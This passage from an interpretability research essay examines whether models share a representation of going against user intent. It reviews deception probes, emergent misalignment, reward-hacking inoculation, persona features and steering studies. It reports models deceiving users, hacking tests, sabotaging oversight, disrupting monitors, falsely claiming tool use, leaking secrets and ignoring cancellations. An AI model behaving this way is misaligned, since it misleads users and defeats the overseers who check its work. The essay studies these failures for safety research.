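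A promise can also be impossible to keep from the start. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, studied assistants that say "I'll remind you tomorrow" when they can't run again until the user writes. With no tools and no information about their own limits, four small open-weight models made an impossible promise or falsely claimed to have arranged something in 45.9% of their responses. The user expects a reminder that will never arrive, but a model that wrongly represents itself as able to send one isn't lying. (A model that does wrong while believing it right poses the same problem for lie detectors.)

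### What deception probes have found

Deception is still the closest thing to promise-breaking that researchers have probed in any depth. The most relevant study is by Merrill and Srivastava (2026), in *The Point of No Return*, because it looks for the moment when a model becomes committed to deceiving someone. It uses five situations in which deception pays but no prompt asks for it: a card game with bluffing, a maze guide who earns money per instruction, an investment adviser on commission, a used-car sale, and a job candidate who can invent a better offer. The researchers stopped a model's reasoning after a given sentence, sampled 50 ways of continuing, and counted how many ended in deception. They count sentence $k$ as a commitment to deceive if it raises that share by more than 0.3:

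$$\Delta_k = p(\text{deceptive} \mid \text{sentences } 1 \text{ to } k) - p(\text{deceptive} \mid \text{sentences } 1 \text{ to } k-1) > 0.3.$$

They then trained classifiers to recognise these sentences in four of the situations and tested them on the fifth. With raw activations from the last layer, AUROCs ranged from 0.645 to 0.714 across four models. Classifiers that used only the words reached at most 0.544. So some of the signal carries over between very different situations, and the vocabulary doesn't explain it. But the scores are modest, and because the classifiers combined many decision trees, the results don't show that the situations share a single direction.

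The same study has some evidence about causes. The researchers used only the card game to select a small set of attention heads, then replaced those heads' activity with activity from honest continuations. In the other four situations, this lowered the probability the models gave to the deceptive sentences by 31% to 77%. Steering one model with a direction from the same heads reduced deception from 63.0% to 51.9% of continuations.

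Merrill and Srivastava point out that their labels are based on what the model does, not what it intends. In the maze, they label any move off the shortest path as deceptive, even an honest wrong turn. That is a flaw in a study of lying, but it brings the labels closer to deviation from intent, because the explorer wanted the shortest path and even an honest mistake deviates from it. Comparing honest wrong turns with deliberate ones would show whether the classifier classifies both the same way.

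The perfect transfer between subjects in *Rift* is weaker evidence than these modest scores, because the same fiction game introduced every lie and none of the honest answers. A later experiment in the same paper took its lies from a bluffing game instead. The mean AUROC for transfer between the two formats was 0.873 within the same model family and 0.821 when the test also switched to a different family. Prompt length may explain part of the transfer between families. When *Rift* padded the honest prompts to the length of the lying ones, without changing the format, transfer from Qwen to Phi-3 dropped from 0.96 to nearly 0, although the padding itself seems to have disturbed Phi-3.

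*Rift* also proposes a measure that should distinguish lies from honest mistakes. If $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$ are the strengths of the independent patterns in a layer's activations, the measure is the share of the total that lies outside the eight strongest,

$$\text{RR} = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{8}\sigma_i}{\sum_i \sigma_i}.$$

The measure was more than twice as high in GPT-2 models that had learned the right answers but gave wrong ones when the prompt contained a trigger as in models that had learned only the wrong answers. The trigger may have contributed to this difference, since the second group's prompts didn't contain it. But if the measure works as intended, the difference is evidence against using a lie detector as a general detector of deviation. Both groups gave the user the same wrong answers, so a signal for deviation should respond to both.

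There may not even be one direction for lying. Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, had models write arguments for correct and incorrect answers to multiple-choice questions. They trained a linear classifier with weights $w$ to distinguish the two kinds of argument, removed its direction from every activation,

$$x \leftarrow x - \frac{w \cdot x}{w \cdot w}\,w,$$

and trained another classifier on what remained. They could repeat this about 20 times in a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, and nearly 100 times in Qwen 14B and DeepSeek 7B, before accuracy fell to chance.

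I doubt that these models have a hundred concepts of deception. Arguments for wrong answers probably differ from arguments for right ones in many ways, such as containing more false claims or more strained wording, and a model may store the same information many times. The models were also told which answer to defend, so the task resembles a debating exercise more than a lie. The result still matters for the search for a shared direction. Even if one direction worked for both lies and bugs, dozens of others could work only for lies, and a probe trained on lies alone might pick any mixture of them.

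Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues built some of the best-known deception probes for *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). According to *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026), they trained the probes on models instructed to be honest or deceptive, then tested them on cases where a model deceives without being told to, such as insider trading. This is a harder test than a new topic alone, because the reason for lying also changes.

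Later tests found large gaps in what probes trained this way can detect. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) describes results from Liars' Bench, a collection of 72,863 lies and honest responses. On a part of it built from hazardous questions, a probe trained on honest and deceptive instructions failed to detect the lies, as did a probe applied after the question "Was your last response deceptive?" Only a probe trained on the benchmark itself succeeded. Ying and colleagues found that earlier probes also missed sycophantic lies, though truth probes transferred better to sycophancy in base models, which have had only the initial training on text, than in the chat models made from them. The later training therefore seems to have made these representations less similar, so how general a representation of lying is may depend on how developers trained the model.

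Role-play also makes the evidence harder to interpret, because an actor can say false things without deceiving anyone. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tested eight earlier probes on personas that state falsehoods, and argues that many deception probes have effectively learned to detect lies. If probes trained on one kind of lie miss other kinds, we have little reason to expect them to detect a sincere promise that the model later breaks. The fictional lies in Meek and colleagues' steered stories don't provide evidence about broken promises either, because the characters were answering questions, not making promises.

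### An experiment with released promises

Much of the material for a better experiment already exists. In *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026) placed assistants in a simulated workplace chat. Alice asks the assistant to book a room once the agenda is final, and it promises to do so in words the researchers wrote. Later, either Alice or a colleague acting without her permission tells it not to bother. Alice's message releases the assistant from its promise, but the colleague's does not.

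Two models made opposite mistakes. In 69% of runs where the person who had requested the task cancelled it directly, Qwen3.5-9B carried it out anyway, often after acknowledging the cancellation. The larger Qwen3.8-27B never did this, but it dropped its promise in 89% of runs where an unauthorised colleague told it to. Adding a written policy on who may cancel to the prompt largely fixed the larger model's mistake. Wei and colleagues measured behaviour, not activations, but they released their code, and Qwen3.8-27B has open weights. It was also the most accurate open model they tested when given the policy, which makes it a good choice for probing.

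In the probing experiment, either Alice or Bob would make the request, and either of them would cancel it. The experimenter would then write the assistant's action into the transcript, so that the model reads every combination regardless of what it would have done.

| Who asked | Who cancelled | Promise still in force? | Assistant books | Assistant doesn't book |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Alice | no | deviation | as wanted |
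| Alice | Bob | yes | as wanted | deviation |
| Bob | Bob | no | deviation | as wanted |
| Bob | Alice | yes | as wanted | deviation |

Let $r$ be +1 if Alice asked and −1 if Bob did, let $c$ be +1 if Alice cancelled and −1 if Bob did, and let $a$ be +1 if the assistant books and −1 if it doesn't. The assistant deviates exactly when $r \cdot c \cdot a = +1$. No single fact or pair of facts predicts whether the assistant deviates. As in the two-by-two design for code, a linear probe could therefore succeed only if the model had combined the facts.

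Wei and colleagues wrote eight kinds of task, including booking a room and emailing a report. Twenty wordings of each, in all eight combinations, would give 1,280 transcripts. The probe should be trained on six kinds of task and tested on the other two, rotating until every kind has been tested. The Gemma study read activations at the action itself, but this probe should read them at a later sentence that is identical in every transcript. A classifier that uses only the words of the transcripts would provide a baseline.

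Several additions would make the results easier to interpret:

- **Ordinary and absent promises.** Some transcripts should have no cancellation, so that the assistant simply keeps or breaks its promise. In others, Alice should mention the meeting without asking for a room, and the assistant should offer nothing. A probe that scores every unbooked room highly has learned to detect inaction.
- **Sincerity.** A private note before the promise could state whether the assistant means to keep it. A lie probe should respond to the note when the assistant makes the promise, while a probe for deviation should respond to what it eventually does.
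- **Surprise.** Without the written policy, Qwen3.8-27B usually drops a promise when a colleague tells it to, so the breach is the more predictable action. A signal for surprise should then be low and a signal for deviation high, provided that the model represents who is owed the promise.
- **Steering.** A direction for deviation should make the assistant drop bookings it still owes *and* make bookings that the right person has cancelled. If it reduces both, it probably represents inaction.

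The assistant also shouldn't announce in advance that it is backing out. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) doesn't count an agreement as abandoned if the agent publicly retracts it first, which is sensible for a study of coordination. But merely warning Alice that it won't book her room doesn't release the assistant from its promise to her.

If the same model also processed examples of bugs, broken instructions and reward hacks, these transcripts would fill in the missing row and column of the transfer table.

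### How broken promises and lies score on the five tests

| Test | Broken promises | Lies |
|---|---|---|
| Reading within one domain | Weak. The one available probe scored 1.00, but it may detect only the choice to defect. | Passed. Boxo and colleagues' probes exceeded 90% accuracy in their best models. |
| Transfer | Not tested. | Mixed. Commitment to deceive carries over to new situations with AUROCs of 0.645 to 0.714, but other probes miss whole kinds of lie. |
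| Intent flip | Not tested on activations. Released promises would make a strict version possible. | Not passed. When Ying and colleagues reversed what the user expected, their probe mostly followed literal truth. |
| Steering | Not tested. | Partial. Steering reduced deception modestly in one model, but in *Rift* it never produced a coherent lie in eight attempts. |
| Rivals | Open. The model's choice of action is a sufficient explanation so far. | Partly excluded. Vocabulary doesn't explain the transfer of commitment to deceive, but prompt format, role-play and conflict with known facts remain possible for other probes. |

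## Training on one kind of violation and finding others: emergent misalignment

If a model has one representation of going against what people want, then training it to do so in one domain might strengthen that representation and make the model misbehave in other domains. In 2025, Betley, Warncke and colleagues found an effect that looks a lot like this. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with code that contained security flaws. The users hadn't asked for the flaws, and the answers didn't mention them. Afterwards the model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

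The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*, and *Nature* published the work in January 2026 as *Training Large Language Models on Narrow Tasks Can Lead to Broad Misalignment*. Another language model graded each answer for alignment (roughly, whether it fits with human values) and for coherence, so that garbled text wouldn't count as misaligned. The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports a rate of 20% on eight selected questions, compared with 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

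### The same insecure code, requested for a class

Betley and colleagues also trained models on two control datasets, described in *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026). One paired the original requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that users openly asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as a course on secure coding. Neither dataset made the models broadly misaligned in the original tests. The second control matters more here because it had the same answers as the harmful dataset and differed only in the requests.

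| | Trained to write insecure code | Trained to write secure code |
|---|---|---|
| Users asked for ordinary code | broad misalignment | almost none |
| Users asked for insecure code for a class | almost none on the standard questions | not part of the design |

This comparison is the closest thing to an intent-flip test in training, but it lacks a condition in which the model gives secure code to a teacher who needs a vulnerable example. The model would then fail to do what the teacher wants without causing damage. Training a model to do this should cause misbehaviour elsewhere if emergent misalignment comes from strengthening a representation of deviation from intent, but not if it comes from strengthening malice.

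The control models can also give misaligned answers when the prompt changes. Dubiński and colleagues repeated the control with GPT-4.1 and again found almost no misalignment on the standard questions. But when they put the same questions inside a message about preparing materials for a class, which said that the purpose was legitimate and that the answer contained no intentional errors, the misalignment rate rose to 7.1%. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero. With GPT-4o, the rate for the control was only 0.3%.

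So for GPT-4.1, asking for the insecure code openly seems to have made part of the misalignment appear only with a cue. This is hard to explain in terms of intent, since the users in the training data got what they asked for. Perhaps the model treated their stated purpose as possibly false. More generally, a low rate of misaligned answers to standard questions is weak evidence that misalignment hasn't spread. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary chat, it gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. When they asked for the answer as a Python string, the rate was 25.0%.

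Nadaf tried the comparison on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B, and got the opposite of the expected order. After training on insecure code, 1.8% to 5.2% of answers were misaligned, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the same code with educational requests. The request did make a difference at the very start of training, however. Let $M$ be the average log-probability of misaligned answers to unrelated questions minus that of aligned answers, and let $L$ be the error that training reduces. The first training step moves the model's weights along $u$, and its effect on $M$ is approximately proportional to $R$:

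$$u = -\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla L), \qquad R = \nabla M \cdot u.$$

$R$ was higher for insecure code than for the educational version in 69% of 75 groups of prompts, but the difference was only about 7% of the effect the two versions shared. A first training step on harmless chat also pushed the model towards misaligned answers slightly more than insecure code did. The user's request therefore has a real but small effect on the training step.

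### Permission to cheat

The insecure-code experiment trained a model on ready-made examples of bad code. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, November 2025) looked for the same effect in models that learn to cheat by themselves. The models first learned about some reward hacks, such as ending the program before the tests can fail, either from a prompt or from documents added to their training. They then trained on coding tasks where those hacks worked. The models that learned to hack also behaved badly in unrelated tests.

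The researchers then used *inoculation prompting*, adding a statement to the training prompts that hacking was acceptable on these tasks. The models still learned to hack, but much less misalignment followed. Like the educational control, this comparison keeps the hack the same and changes only the stated wishes.

Outside Anthropic the results are mixed. In March 2026, Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute published an open replication, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, with four models from the Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS families. The models usually learned to hack, but what followed varied a lot:

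| Model and run (hacks described in training documents) | Frames a colleague | Disrupts a monitor | Misaligned on the questions from Betley and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first run | 65% | 4% | 2.5% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | 39% | 10% | 3.5% |
| Olmo 32B, first run | 25% | 9% | 2.1% |
| Olmo 32B, second run | 15% | 15% | 2.7% |

Both GPT-OSS models failed to learn the hacks in this version of the experiment. In Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS 120B, the documents about hacking raised overall misalignment before any practice on coding tasks, so some of the later misbehaviour may not come from hacking. A comparison model that couldn't hack also became somewhat misaligned, so Olmo 7B's increase over it was less clear than the 65% suggests.

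Golechha and colleagues tested inoculation only on Olmo 7B, where it didn't clearly help. The runs with the highest rates of framing a colleague and disrupting a monitor used inoculation prompts. Golechha and colleagues suggest that open models may associate hacking with wrongdoing less strongly than Claude does, in which case giving them permission to hack would have little effect. These runs also used a penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point, and later runs suggested that this penalty reduces misalignment even without inoculation.

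*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports a result closer to Anthropic's. Misalignment rose as its models began to hack, but inoculation prompts kept it close to the level of models that never hacked. A model trained on documents saying that hacking is compatible with good behaviour expressed this belief when questioned, defended it in debate and described its own hacks more favourably. But this training didn't inoculate the model. A model can apparently endorse hacking in general and still become more broadly misaligned when it learns to hack.

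Some training done before the harmful fine-tuning can still reduce how far misalignment spreads. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) gave models an inoculating framing at an earlier stage, then fine-tuned them on risky advice. Misalignment outside the domain of that advice fell from 41% to 17%, about as much as with ordinary inoculation prompts.

### Does inoculation work by giving permission?

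Telling a model that hacking is allowed changes what the developer appears to want, and it also makes a hack a less surprising continuation of the prompt. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that the second effect alone may be enough.

They trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with different system prompts and tested it without them. The prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced emergent misalignment. So did a prompt saying that the model often writes code with a subtle error but is otherwise helpful, harmless and honest. This second prompt describes the errors without requesting or permitting them, and the code is still just as bad for a user who wanted it to work. A nearly identical prompt that didn't mention errors had no such effect.

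Tan and colleagues propose that when a prompt already accounts for a trait, training puts less pressure on the model to change everywhere. They think the educational requests worked the same way. A second paper with the same main title, by Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), fits this explanation. They inoculated models against learning to hack by asking for code that works only on the supplied tests. The prompts that most strongly elicited the bad behaviour before training also best prevented models from learning it.

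Surprise is therefore a serious alternative explanation for the training results as well as the probing results. The educational control shows that a model's wider behaviour depends on how the code relates to the request, but the effect could arise because the code is unexpected rather than because it goes against what the user wanted.

### Acting against people, or acting as a bad character?

Two popular explanations address why training on one kind of violation leads to others. One is that training strengthens a shared representation of acting against what people want. The other is that it strengthens a character who behaves badly, and the model then answers everything as that character would. Both explanations fit the case of insecure code, because a programmer who secretly adds flaws to a customer's software is acting against what the customer wants and also behaving badly.

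The two theories differ on training data that is odd or sinister but doesn't violate anyone's wishes. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned models to express unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. This also caused emergent misalignment, although an odd answer doesn't obviously violate the wishes of a user who asks what music the model likes. Dubiński and colleagues describe a more extreme case, in which 90 training examples matched facts about Hitler's life but were individually harmless (for example, that the favourite composer is Wagner). When a question used the same formatting as those examples, GPT-4.1 often called itself Hitler, and 11% of its answers were misaligned. A theory about character can easily explain these results, which are harder to explain with a theory about violated wishes.

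The spread of misbehaviour alone doesn't show whether either representation existed before training. Training changes many weights at once, and a change that helps a model write insecure code may also weaken whatever makes it polite or cautious elsewhere. Two kinds of misbehaviour could then both become more common even if the model had represented them separately. To show that training used an existing representation, researchers have to find it in the original model, or at least without using the harmful training data.

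### Features for villains and sarcasm

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They first showed that the effect isn't specific to code. GPT-4o also became broadly misaligned when trained on incorrect advice about health, law, cars, mathematics and several other subjects. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong advice, which often reads like a joke.

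They then trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's activations while it processed ordinary pre-training text. They steered with each of the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most after the harmful fine-tuning. The feature with the strongest effect was active on the speech of morally questionable characters and on attempts to make a chatbot play a character without rules. The researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature. Steering the original model towards it caused misalignment, and steering the fine-tuned models away from it suppressed misalignment. Several other features with strong effects represented sarcasm, including sarcastic bad advice.

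The autoencoder was trained on ordinary text, so the bad advice did not create these features. They seem to represent characters and tones of voice much more than what somebody wanted. In another part of the study, reasoning models rewarded for incorrect answers sometimes wrote in their reasoning about playing a different character, such as a "bad boy persona".

The effects of steering also point away from a single representation of deviation:

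| Misbehaviour | GPT-4o | Steered towards the toxic persona | Trained on bad advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends illegal acts | 0% | 54% | 83% to 96% |
| Writes vulnerable code | 8% | 36% | 53% to 84% |
| Gives incorrect facts | 0% | 0% | 61% to 92% |

The toxic persona feature made GPT-4o's answers more criminal but no less accurate. Someone who asks a factual question wants a true answer, so a feature for deviation from intent should also have increased incorrect facts (the last row). A feature for sarcasm and satire did increase them, to 22%, so the damage from training on bad advice seems to involve several features with different effects.

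The same feature rose in a version of GPT-4o that Wang and colleagues had trained on reward hacks, although less than in the broadly misaligned models. That version scored 0% on their main test of misalignment. But it sabotaged oversight in 45.7% of cases, compared with 22.9% for a version trained on honest solutions, and claimed to have used tools it didn't have in 17.8%, compared with 6.6%. This is a real link between hacking and other misconduct, and it doesn't require the model to become a cartoon villain. When the researchers searched for features behind these particular failures, they found separate ones for deception and for descriptions of crimes. (The directions that control reward hacking also affect lying in stories.)

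A later OpenAI study looked for features that contribute to bad answers, whether or not training had made them more active. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, gave each feature a score

$$\delta_i = -(g \cdot d_i)\,\big((a - \bar a) \cdot d_i\big),$$

where $a$ is the activation, $\bar a$ its average over many prompts, $d_i$ the feature's direction, and $g$ the gradient of the model's error on a given answer. The score is high when the feature is unusually active and its activity makes that answer more likely. They averaged it over the prompt, then subtracted the score for a good answer from the score for a bad answer to the same prompt.

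They applied this to two models, one that had become broadly misaligned after training on bad health information and one that sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it shouldn't. The same feature ranked highest for both. Steering towards it increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable endorsement by 40%, more than any other feature they tested.

A general representation of deviation could produce this striking overlap between two kinds of failure, but so could an over-the-top tone, because a model writing in that tone will both rant and flatter. The evidence about the feature fits the tone explanation. The words most closely associated with it include "outrage", "screaming" and "utterly", and the texts that activate it most are heated political arguments. Dupre la Tour and Mossing call it the "provocative" feature. An over-the-top tone would do much less to explain a quiet bug or a forgotten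 promise.

In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, many features linked to misalignment also became stronger after fine-tuning on *good* medical advice, though usually by less than after bad advice. Perhaps chat training suppresses these features and almost any further training partly lifts the suppression. A rise in such a feature is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned to go against anyone's wishes. The features do affect behaviour, though, since switching off ten of them in the models trained on bad advice made misaligned answers less common.

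### Do separately damaged models end up alike?

If different harmful datasets strengthen the same representation, the resulting models should change in similar ways. Soligo, Turner and colleagues reported similar changes in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They computed a difference-in-means direction between misaligned and aligned answers in each model, and the cosine similarities between these directions were mostly above 0.8.

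In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) also found some shared components. They trained three copies of Qwen2.5-3B, one each on bad advice about medicine, finance and extreme sports, then ranked 368 attention heads by how far each one moved the model towards misalignment. Three heads were among the top five in all three copies. When they replaced the output of each copy's top five heads with the original model's output, misalignment fell from 38.9% to 22.9% in the medical copy, from 50.7% to 12.5% in the finance copy, and from 41.7% to 11.1% in the sports copy. The test used only nine prompts, but replacing random sets of heads worked less well in every case.

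In all three datasets, someone asks for advice and gets a harmful answer, so the convergence might not extend to other violations. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* by adding datasets in other formats.

| Model | Directions compared | Mean cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 32B | bad medical advice and risky financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo 32B | bad medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
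| Qwen 32B | bad medical advice and unpopular tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen 32B | bad medical advice and the same advice written as code | 0.46 |

The direction learned from bad medical advice is more similar to the one learned from an unusual taste in music than to the one learned from bad medical advice inside a Python function. Format evidently accounts for much of the similarity between directions. In the Olmo model trained on bad medical advice, removing that model's own direction lowered misalignment from 4.48% to 1.30%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction raised it to 15.28%.

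A low cosine means that we shouldn't expect a misalignment direction from one dataset to work on another, though, like other failed transfers, it doesn't prove that nothing is shared. Li and colleagues also found that the fine-tuned models gave the most malicious answers to prompts that the original model already represented as similar to the training data (an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and malice). Prompting a model to act evil didn't consistently produce this pattern, so the fine-tuned models hadn't simply adopted an evil character on every prompt.

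Nadaf controlled for format in a different way. Qwen2.5-14B was given the same response twice, once after a description of the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a description of the same speaker as careful. Every token of the response is identical, so the difference in activations can't come from the response itself. Before any harmful training, Nadaf did this in four domains, including code, and found a small set of directions for each. The sets overlapped by 0.513 on average, compared with 0.0008 for random directions.

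Adding these directions to the original model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. Removing them throughout training on bad advice lowered misalignment from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions made no difference. But removing these directions also stopped the model from giving the bad advice it was being trained on, so it may have prevented the model from representing a bad adviser at all.

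This is the best evidence that harmful training uses something already in the model. It also resembles an intent flip, because the text stays fixed while its context changes, but the change is in who is speaking rather than in what anybody asked for. For a direct comparison, researchers would have to extract directions from the same model using an intent flip on code, without describing the programmer. If those directions overlapped strongly with Nadaf's, the two explanations would be harder to separate than they look.

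### One steering vector, several kinds of misconduct

*Steering towards "automated grading" degrades alignment*, a research post about Qwen3.6-27B, reports a broad change in behaviour without any harmful training. Its steering vector comes from 270 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair contain the same task, but one says that a script will check the answer and the other says that a human will evaluate it. None of the prompts mention cheating or harm.

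Steering towards the script made Qwen more likely to let someone die in one test scenario and to leak company secrets in another. In text adventure games, it sought more power and killed more often. On questions about common misconceptions, it more often chose answers it recognized as false, reasoning that they might be the expected answers on a trivia test. Steering towards the human made it more likely to give a better answer even when doing so would lower its score.

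Reward hacks usually succeed in automated tests, so the model may have learned to treat that setting as a game to exploit. But steering didn't affect every kind of misconduct in the same way. Steering towards the script reduced deception and manipulation in the text adventures and slightly improved behaviour in a blackmail scenario. Steering towards the human increased flattery and hacking on ImpossibleBench, though Qwen usually explained at length why it had written those hacks, which at least lets a user object. A direction for going against people's wishes shouldn't make a model both more violent and less deceptive.

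A reader of the post rebuilt the vector and split it into two parts, one for whether a machine or a person grades the answer and one for whether the grade rewards exact correctness or overall quality. Reward hacking and false answers followed the first part, and harm in the agent scenarios followed the second. The reader also compared the vector with several others. The one closest in meaning to deviation from intent contrasts optimising a metric with serving the purpose behind it, and its cosine with the vector was 0.275. The cosine for a contrast between ruthlessness and ethics was 0.02.

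Some of the larger effects may also be artefacts. At high strength, flipping the sign of a random vector of the same size moved the rate of leaking secrets between 48% and 94%. The violence result looks more reliable at a third of that strength, where the original vector moved the rate from 54% to 88% and the random one only from 66% to 72%.

### How emergent misalignment scores on the five tests

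| Test | Result for emergent misalignment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reading within one domain | Passed for whole models | The rise in the toxic persona feature separated every misaligned version of GPT-4o from the aligned ones. It wasn't a test of whether a single answer went against a request. |
| Transfer | Mixed | Harmful training in one domain causes misbehaviour in others, and models trained on different bad advice change in similar ways. Directions from advice and from insecure code have little in common. |
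| Intent flip | Partly passed in training | Requesting the insecure code or permitting the hack often limits the damage. A prompt that only describes the flaws does so too, and the results vary between models. |
| Steering | Passed, with a caveat | Single features and vectors change several kinds of misconduct. They leave others alone or move them the opposite way. |
| Rivals | Mostly open | A bad character, a provocative tone and surprise each explain some of the results at least as well as deviation from intent. |

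## Moral wrongs, bad grammar and low prices: is the shared signal only "bad"?

If emergent misalignment comes from a badly behaved persona, the model must represent a character. A simpler explanation, which requires no character, is that the model has one general representation of good and bad. Bugs, rigged tests, lies and broken promises are all bad, so the model would respond to all of them without representing what anyone wanted. This would explain the link between hacking and lying, and much of the spread of misconduct after harmful training.

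If this is right, kinds of goodness that people easily tell apart should run together inside models. In some models they do.

### Low grammar marks for bad deeds

The February 2026 study *Value Entanglement* compares moral, grammatical and economic value. The researchers started with 17 sentences about actions ranging from very wrong to very good, such as selling counterfeit cancer medication or donating a kidney to a stranger. They wrote four versions of each, with between zero and about four grammatical mistakes, which gave 68 sentences whose morality and grammar varied independently. They made another 68 by adding a background object at four price levels. In the kidney sentence, for example, the nurse wears a $25 Casio or a $7,500 Omega.

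For each sentence, 41 native English speakers rated its grammar and another 41 rated its morality, on scales from −10 to +10. The correlation between the two sets of averages was only 0.05. The ground truth for price was the retail price. The models' ratings correlated with the human averages and retail prices as follows.

| Model | Grammar ratings: with human grammar | Grammar ratings: with human morality | Price ratings: with actual price | Price ratings: with human morality |
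|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.14 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.96 | 0.09 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.96 | 0.08 | 0.78 | 0.28 |

Qwen2.5 7B gave a grammar rating of −3.77 to "I abandoned my children at a rest stop because they were being difficult", which contains no mistakes. It gave 9.29 to a sentence about spending retirement money on clean water for villages in a drought.

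The distortion runs almost entirely from morality to other judgments. Qwen2.5 7B's moral ratings had a correlation of 0.97 with human moral ratings and 0.06 with human grammar ratings, so describing a kidney donation in bad grammar didn't lower its moral rating. A single undifferentiated sense of "good" should have distorted the moral ratings too. It looks more as if these models represent morality fairly accurately and this representation affects their other judgments.

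Most of the open-weight models showed the confusion with grammar, but none of the closed ones did. Qwen3 32B, which has open weights, didn't show it either, and the number of parameters had almost no relation to it. Models from the same family tended to be similar, so the cause may be how developers train them.

Closed models did mix up morality and price, but that result is harder to interpret because the models had to rate the economic value of each *sentence*, and the researchers never gave people the same task. A person who reads about a watch and a donated kidney could also reasonably put a price on the kidney.

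### Reversing the moral direction

The activations show a similar overlap. The researchers built a moral direction from the difference in mean activations between 48 good deeds and 48 bad ones. They built a grammar direction from correct and incorrect sentences, and a price direction from expensive and cheap objects (a Fabergé egg and a plastic Easter egg, for instance). At layer 21 of Qwen2.5 7B, the test sentences' scores on the moral and grammar directions correlated at 0.75. This is the highest correlation at any layer, so it overstates the typical overlap.

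Morality and price had a correlation of 0.37 at layer 9 but −0.80 at layer 17, where better deeds scored as cheaper. Gemma 2 9B and Mistral Small 24B showed the same change of sign. One general "good" signal probably could not produce both the positive and the negative correlation.

To test whether the moral direction affects the other ratings, the researchers reversed it. If $\hat m$ is the moral direction scaled to length 1, they replaced each activation $x$ at one layer with

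$$x \leftarrow x - 2(x \cdot \hat m)\,\hat m.$$

Subtracting the projection twice flips its sign instead of just removing it. In Qwen2.5 7B, flipping the sign lowered the correlation between the model's moral ratings and human ones from 0.92 to 0.68 on a separate set of scenarios, but didn't affect ratings of unrelated qualities such as the size of animals. Moral information had evidently been interfering with grammar and price ratings, because the flip moved grammar ratings closer to the human ones and raised the correlation between price ratings and real prices from 0.20 to 0.55 at the best layer.

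The improvement is a little puzzling, though. Suppose a grammar rating is $g + cm$, where $g$ is the true grammar score, $m$ is the morality of the deed and $c$ is how much morality leaks into the rating. Flipping the moral part gives $g - cm$, which is just as distorted. The ratings should improve only if the model also stores moral information along other directions, because the flipped part then cancels some of the rest. The researchers found that removing the direction once didn't work reliably, and they suggest this may be because the model stores the information redundantly. If they are right, subtracting one "badness" direction from a detector wouldn't remove all the badness.

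The same overlap appeared in base models, so chat training alone didn't create it. The researchers suspect that emergent misalignment has the same cause, and that harmful training reverses one kind of value and changes the others with it, but they haven't tested this.

### Good, true and "yes"

The overlap may extend to truth. *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models* (Lu, Song and Wang, 2025) gave Qwen2.5-14B 175 statements to support or oppose, such as one about legal abortion, and found the axis along which its activations varied most. Scores on this axis correlated at 0.964 with scores on an axis for pleasant and unpleasant words, and at 0.995 with scores on an axis for true and false claims about alphabetical order. Steering the model along the first axis made it invent bad arguments. For example, it defended the claim that "ice" comes before "house"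 in the alphabet by stating that *i* comes before *h*.

Any two directions that both separate true claims from false ones will give highly correlated scores, even if the angle between them is wide, so a correlation of 0.995 doesn't mean that the two directions are nearly identical. In these tasks the model is also about to approve or reject something, so the axis may partly represent its upcoming answer. A direction for "yes" and "no" would respond to bugs and broken promises whenever the model had to judge them. A probe for deviation should therefore read activations while the model is working, before anyone asks whether the work is right.

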